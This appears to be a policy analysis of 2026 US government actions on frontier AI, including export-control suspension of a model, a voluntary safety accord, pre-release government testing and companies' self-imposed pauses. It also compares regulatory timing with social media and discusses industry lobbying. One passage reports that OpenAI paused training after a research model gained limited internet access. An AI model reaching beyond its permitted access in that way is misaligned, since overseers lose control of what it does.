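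Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of its steps. None of the measures they describe requires a company to delay a release. If an auditor found that a company's controls were failing, the company's own board would decide what to do. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board.

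*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a less frantic race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord commits the companies' boards to look at safety reports, which could make it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know of a problem. But it gives the government less influence over launch dates than its informal request to OpenAI did in June.

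### Later releases

The government continued to get access to some models before the public did. Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. The White House's September request about Britain's testers suggests the administration expected to test new models first.

It is not publicly known whether these tests delayed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Neither the companies nor the government appear to have announced an earlier planned date for any of the three or attributed a delay to a review. Astra is the most surprising case because OpenAI placed it in the "critical" category for hacking, which GPT-5.6 had not reached, so the reasoning behind the June request would seem to apply even more strongly. Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5, listed in its *Claude Fable 5.2* as Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

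Companies may now avoid delays by starting the reviews earlier, while their own tests are still running. OpenAI could hardly have planned for this in June, when the procedure did not exist. Officials may also have privately objected to a launch and obtained a delay that nobody announced. The framework's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell these two possibilities apart.

### Delays the companies chose

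Companies imposed some longer delays on themselves. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public for about two months before launching Fable 5, though the government's limits on Mythos Preview overlapped with that period.

OpenAI's pauses mainly concerned training. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that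 pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research.

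The six-week pause in training is more than three times as long as the government's delay to GPT-5.6. But it may not delay a launch by six weeks, because a company can use the time for smaller experiments or shorten later steps. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's halt to general releases affects the public more directly and has no fixed end date.

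These decisions should not count as delays caused by a government, even if the events of June made the companies more cautious. Their weakness is that the companies can reverse them. If a competitor launched a better model in January, Anthropic would face commercial pressure to do the same, and no law would require it to spend longer repairing its filters.

### For and against quick executive action

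The strongest reason for acting through the executive branch was that there was no alternative. Congress had debated licensing since 2023 without passing it, and the models' hacking ability improved much faster than legislation moved. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 within three days of launch. The European Commission could not have legally required the same until August, and California's frontier law has no approval stage.

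Quick action is also easier to defend if officials can undo it. They lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had added a safeguard, and the request to OpenAI lasted less than two weeks. If the weakness had been as serious as Sacks believed, 19 days without one new model would have been a minor loss compared with attacks on hospitals or banks. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout.

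That argument assumes that the suspension did not harm security, which is doubtful. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, while attackers could use the weaker models that had reproduced the Amazon results. Rozenshtein noted that the ban on foreign employees might have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair Fable 5's safeguards. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, export controls are also a poor tool for software because they depend on physical chokepoints where officials can check goods.

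The government also treated companies unevenly. It reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to act, so this history doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. But outsiders have little basis for ruling that out, because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

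RUSI argues that without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone, and that a company in Anthropic's position has little power to refuse voluntary access. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which made open conflict with the administration especially damaging. Foreign users had even less influence. The June order showed allied governments and companies that they could lose an American model overnight, and RUSI expects this to strengthen calls for home-grown alternatives and for open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

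Some critics object to the framework because it adds a form of government review, not because the review is too weak. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the process covered, what criteria officials used or why they reached their decisions. Under a formal approval rule, such as the one for new drugs, applicants at least know who decides and by when.

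Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the unprecedented use of export law had also made developers' customers worry about future interventions. Spencer Fane advised companies to rewrite their contracts to cover what happens if a government order suddenly makes a model unavailable, and to make sure they could switch to another.

Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Congress to replace this arrangement with a law that sets standards and a defined process. The suspension power in the House's FRONTIER Act would do part of this. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce could still have suspended Fable 5 before holding a hearing, but he would have had to make a finding of catastrophic risk. A report of flaws that a small, cheap model could also find would have been weak evidence for that finding.

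## Why AI drew attention sooner, and how far the comparison holds

American officials took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, whereas Facebook operated for more than eight years before the FTC issued a final order against it. Several factors could explain this difference, but its size depends heavily on which dates one compares.

### The starting date

The ratio of about 31 to 1 in the time to the first chief-executive hearing counts from Facebook's founding and ChatGPT's launch, but other starting dates are also reasonable. Facebook's count could start on 26 September 2006, when the site opened to the general public. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, call that opening a pivotal moment, because millions of people then joined a service that made its money from their attention and personal data. OpenAI's count could start on 14 February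 2019, when it published the smallest version of GPT-2, or on 11 June 2020, when it gave selected developers access to GPT-3.

The table shows how many times longer Congress took to question Mark Zuckerberg than Sam Altman, for each pair of starting dates.

| Start of the AI count | Days until Altman's hearing | Facebook counted from 2004 (5,179 days) | Facebook counted from 2006 (4,214 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
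| GPT-2, 2019 | 1,552 | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1,069 | 4.8 times | 3.9 times |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 167 | 31.0 times | 25.2 times |

Congress was faster with AI in every case. It took about 5 times as long to question Facebook's chief executive as OpenAI's, counting from Facebook's closed beginnings and GPT-3's closed trial, and about 25 times as long counting from Facebook's public opening and ChatGPT's. The second comparison seems fairer because legislators have little reason to question a chief executive about a product their voters have never seen. Anyone could download GPT-2 in 2019, but few people besides programmers had a use for it.

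The choice of witness affects the measured delay even more. Facebook's chief privacy officer testified to Congress in June 2006, 90 days before the site opened to everyone. If that hearing counts and the delay is measured from the public opening, the delay is negative.

### The number of users

Meta (2018) reported that Facebook had 2.20 billion monthly users on 31 March 2018, ten days before Zuckerberg testified. OpenAI published no comparable figure for May 2023. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users in December 2022, according to ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023), and 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023).

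When Congress first questioned Facebook's chief executive, Facebook had 22 times as many users as ChatGPT was estimated to have in January. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) puts ChatGPT at 123 million monthly unique visitors, which would make the ratio 18. The true ratio was probably lower, since ChatGPT kept growing until the hearing with OpenAI's chief executive.

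ChatGPT's faster growth explains about a third of the difference between how long Congress took to question Zuckerberg and how long it took to question Altman. Facebook took 1,665 days to reach 100 million users, in August 2008, and ChatGPT took about 62. That accounts for roughly 1,600 of the 5,012 extra days that Congress took to question Zuckerberg. Once each service had 100 million users, Congress waited another 3,514 days to question Zuckerberg and about 105 to question Altman.

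TikTok also grew quickly without an early hearing. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* found that TikTok had more users than ChatGPT at the same age for about two and a half years. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, first testified to Congress in March 2023, five and a half years after the app's international launch. UBS, however, estimated that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two. The two sources count users differently. The News in Data uses OpenAI's weekly totals for ChatGPT, and its TikTok figures include people who came from Musical.ly, an app that TikTok absorbed in 2018.

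Some of the later government steps on AI no longer look early when timing is measured by number of users. The European Commission's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, the same month ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users. The FTC's order against Facebook became final in August 2012, about a month before Facebook reached a billion monthly users. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach its billion, while Facebook took 103. By late September 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

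### What made governments act sooner

Legislators often cited regret over social media, as Senator Richard Blumenthal did when he opened Altman's hearing. Charlotte Slaiman, a former FTC lawyer, said that day that both parties seemed more open to federal intervention than in the early days of social media, according to Marketplace's *Congress hasn’t had the best record of regulating new tech*. The interviewer in Marketplace's *What do generative AI and social media have in common* suggested that people were more sceptical of AI from the start because the harms of social media had once been harder to imagine. A speaker from generation Z expressed similar regret to Canadian legislators, saying that the promises of an unregulated internet had "turned out to be lies", according to openparliament.ca.

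But regret alone can't explain the timing. It was already common in 2019, when the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, yet neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 led to Altman testifying before Congress. Regret probably made legislators receptive, and ChatGPT then gave them and their voters something to try for themselves.

AI leaders also warned about their own products unusually early. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. On 24 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. All three then signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak announced the Bletchley summit two weeks after the meeting. By contrast, Zuckerberg published his appeal for internet rules in March 2019, a year after his first hearing.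 The timing in Britain suggests the warnings had an effect, although the government may have been planning a summit anyway. They do less to explain Italy's order against ChatGPT, which followed a data breach.

Fear of catastrophic misuse was a smaller part of the early debate than it later became. *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023), an article published nine days after the Senate hearing, mentioned chemical weapons and software vulnerabilities, but most of the harms it listed were familiar from social media, such as conspiracy theories, election manipulation, fraud and unsuitable content for children. Fear of weapons and cyberattacks played a much larger part in President Biden's reporting order, the government testing institutes and the American interventions of June 2026.

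Nuclear power is a weaker precedent for AI than Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested to Marketplace. He found it encouraging that Americans quickly agreed they could not leave nuclear power to private companies. But the US government had developed the technology itself and used it in a bomb before Congress allowed private reactors, under licence, in 1954. With AI, private companies had the technology first, and governments had to catch up.

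Rivalry with China prompted government action on both social platforms and AI. Sanders and Schneier describe the law banning TikTok as Congress's only act designed to substantially limit the social and political effects of platforms, and that law rested on fear of Chinese influence and data collection. Similar fears led to the controls on chip exports. The Commerce Department later used the legal powers behind those controls against Anthropic.

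Rivalry with China is also an argument against restricting American developers. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's claim that fifty sets of state rules would slow its work and help China. Cooperating with China is politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts to discuss AI safety in 2026, Fox News described him as "cozying up" to Chinese officials and the *Washington Post* called his idea a dangerous fantasy, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Competition with China therefore helps explain why Washington intervenes at its borders, but it also makes laws requiring testing at home harder to pass.

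### Where the parallel is weak

American rules for platforms mostly concern what people post or see, and the First Amendment limits what the government can do about either. In 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed letting people sue platforms whose algorithms promoted health misinformation, which the health department would define. The R Street Institute points out that this would have let each administration decide what counted as misinformation. It adds that US courts have treated algorithms as speech, so the government needs a stronger reason to regulate them. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon raises fewer of these problems.

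AI rules can also raise First Amendment problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could try a similar argument against a law that makes it publish its views on catastrophic risk.

The First Amendment also explains less of the platforms' history than it seems to. It does not bind the EU, yet the EU's Digital Services Act took effect more than 19 years after Facebook's launch. In the United States, it did not prevent Congress from passing a general privacy law, which the R Street Institute supports, but Congress has never passed one.

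Another difference is that many platform harms grow with the number of users and the time they spend on the service. A social network with a thousand members can't do much to an election, and its members can leave easily because most of their friends are elsewhere. But a model that could help design a biological weapon might cause a disaster with one user. The government limited the distribution of Mythos Preview when only chosen organisations had access, which shows why the number of users can be a poor guide to danger. Waiting until the harm is obvious would be a much worse policy for such models than it was for Facebook.

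Other AI harms, including fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots and unnoticed errors, build up gradually, and for these the comparison with platforms holds fairly well. Carlton and Neikrie cite Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which gave teenagers dangerous advice within days of its launch.

Frontier AI also has few leading developers, because few companies can afford to train the models. This makes informal agreements easier. The White House needed only seven companies for its first voluntary commitments in July 2023. But a handful of companies also dominated social media by the 2018 hearings, and that did not help Congress pass a law. The small number of AI developers probably explains the speed of voluntary agreements better than the speed of legislation. It also does little to help governments control smaller companies that adapt downloadable models.

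### Whether delay let business models harden

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that governments waited too long to regulate platforms. Advertising, they write, led platforms to seek as much attention as possible and collect ever more data to target adverts. Users found it hard to leave because their friends, photos and messages were there. Dominance also gave the platforms money to resist new laws. Carlton and Neikrie, who worked for the reform groups Center for Humane Technology and Issue One, likewise warned of a "narrow window" before generative AI became too entangled with society to hold to account.

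Facebook's accounts support the claim that its business had become hard to change. In the first quarter of 2018, all but $171 million of its $11.97 billion in revenue came from advertising, so a strict limit on advertising would have threatened nearly 99% of its revenue. Its profit that quarter was $4.99 billion, about the same as the penalty the FTC imposed the following year.

Vanian (2018), in *Facebook Escapes Recent Data Privacy Scandals with Big Profit Gain*, noted that Facebook's revenue had risen 49% in a year and that the scandals and hearings did not seem to have hurt earnings much. This is limited evidence because the quarter ended two weeks after newspapers reported the Cambridge Analytica affair, and before Zuckerberg testified.

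It is less certain that earlier rules would have prevented the problem. The FTC's order against Facebook came early enough to stop the Cambridge Analytica transfer but lacked effective checks. The business model could also still be changed. In 2021 Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Apple could have such a large effect because it controlled apps' access to iPhones, which no American regulator did.

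Schneier and Sanders predicted in March 2024 that AI companies would come under pressure to put adverts in chatbot conversations, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. They recommended limits on such advertising, stronger antitrust enforcement, rules that let people move their data to a competitor, and publicly developed AI. The frontier laws in California and New York include none of these measures, because they address catastrophic risk. Governments may have paid attention to AI early and still be letting its business model become difficult to change.

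### Whether hasty rules did damage

The R Street Institute draws the opposite lesson. It claims that nearly a decade of hurried efforts to regulate social media did more harm than good, but it concedes that few such bills passed in the United States. Bills that failed could not have closed websites or silenced users, though they may have wasted legislators' time.

The 2018 law that removed Section 230 immunity for certain sex trafficking claims is a better example for its case. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the bill's passage, saying it could not take the legal risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had hardly used the law's new criminal offence. The law apparently led to the removal of a lot of lawful content for little benefit. But Congress passed it 22 years after Section 230, so its problems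 came more from poor design than from haste.

The R Street Institute's warnings about age checks have held up less well. It called most such proposals impossible to implement and noted that Australia had dropped a plan for checks on explicit content in 2023. Australia has since introduced an age limit for social media, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The institute's privacy objections remain serious, because hackers could steal the identity documents that sites collect.

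Ronald Bailey (2023) made a related argument about AI in *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, opposing the bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity. He cited Jess Miers of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, who said that independent developers could not cope with a flood of lawsuits. She argued that the immunity should cover ChatGPT because it produces nothing until a user prompts it.

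Miers's legal argument is doubtful, since a chatbot composes its answer while a search engine mostly points to text that others wrote. The industry's growth also doesn't seem to have depended on Section 230 immunity, since ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users even though no court had settled whether the law protects it. But ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence about the small developers Miers had in mind, who can't afford OpenAI's lawyers. The R Street Institute itself considered AI bills generally gentler and more careful than those aimed at platforms, but it made an exception for this bill, objecting that a company could be sued because a user had spellchecked a fraudulent document.

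### Whether companies asked for rules in order to weaken them

OpenAI was lobbying in Europe before it released ChatGPT. Three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, according to documents Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. That September, the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It opposed an amendment that would have classified AI as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, and to be allowed to make quick safety updates without a long official assessment.

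The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI opposed and put separate, lighter duties on foundation models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. That same month, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

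OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. OpenAI's influence is hard to separate from that of Google and Microsoft, which had lobbied for similar changes. The lobbying probably helped to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, but the final Act, which followed the Parliament's text, still requires developers of the most powerful models, including OpenAI, to test them and reduce systemic risks.

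In the United States, AI companies lobbied more as Congress and the White House took more interest in them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two companies spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, a record.

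POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The older companies still spend more on lobbying individually. Google spent around $6.5 million in the first half of the year, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Not all of this spending concerns AI. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million spent by 11 technology companies and their trade associations from January to March, and linked it to the platforms' court defeats.

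These sums are small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that AI companies and their backers put into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted a single national framework to override state laws and tried to defeat legislators who favoured tougher rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Stan reports that Anthropic restricted its own contribution to policy education.

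A company's positions on particular proposals are better evidence of what it wants than its lobbying spending, which shows only how hard it is lobbying. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind as Chinese competitors improved, or he may have found licensing easier to support when Congress was unlikely to pass it. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It gave the amended SB 1047 qualified support, but in 2026 it circulated a federal bill that safety advocates considered weak.

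Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo in 2023 that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. The evidence supports this criticism better than the broader claim that the companies asked for regulation in order to weaken it, which it does not prove.
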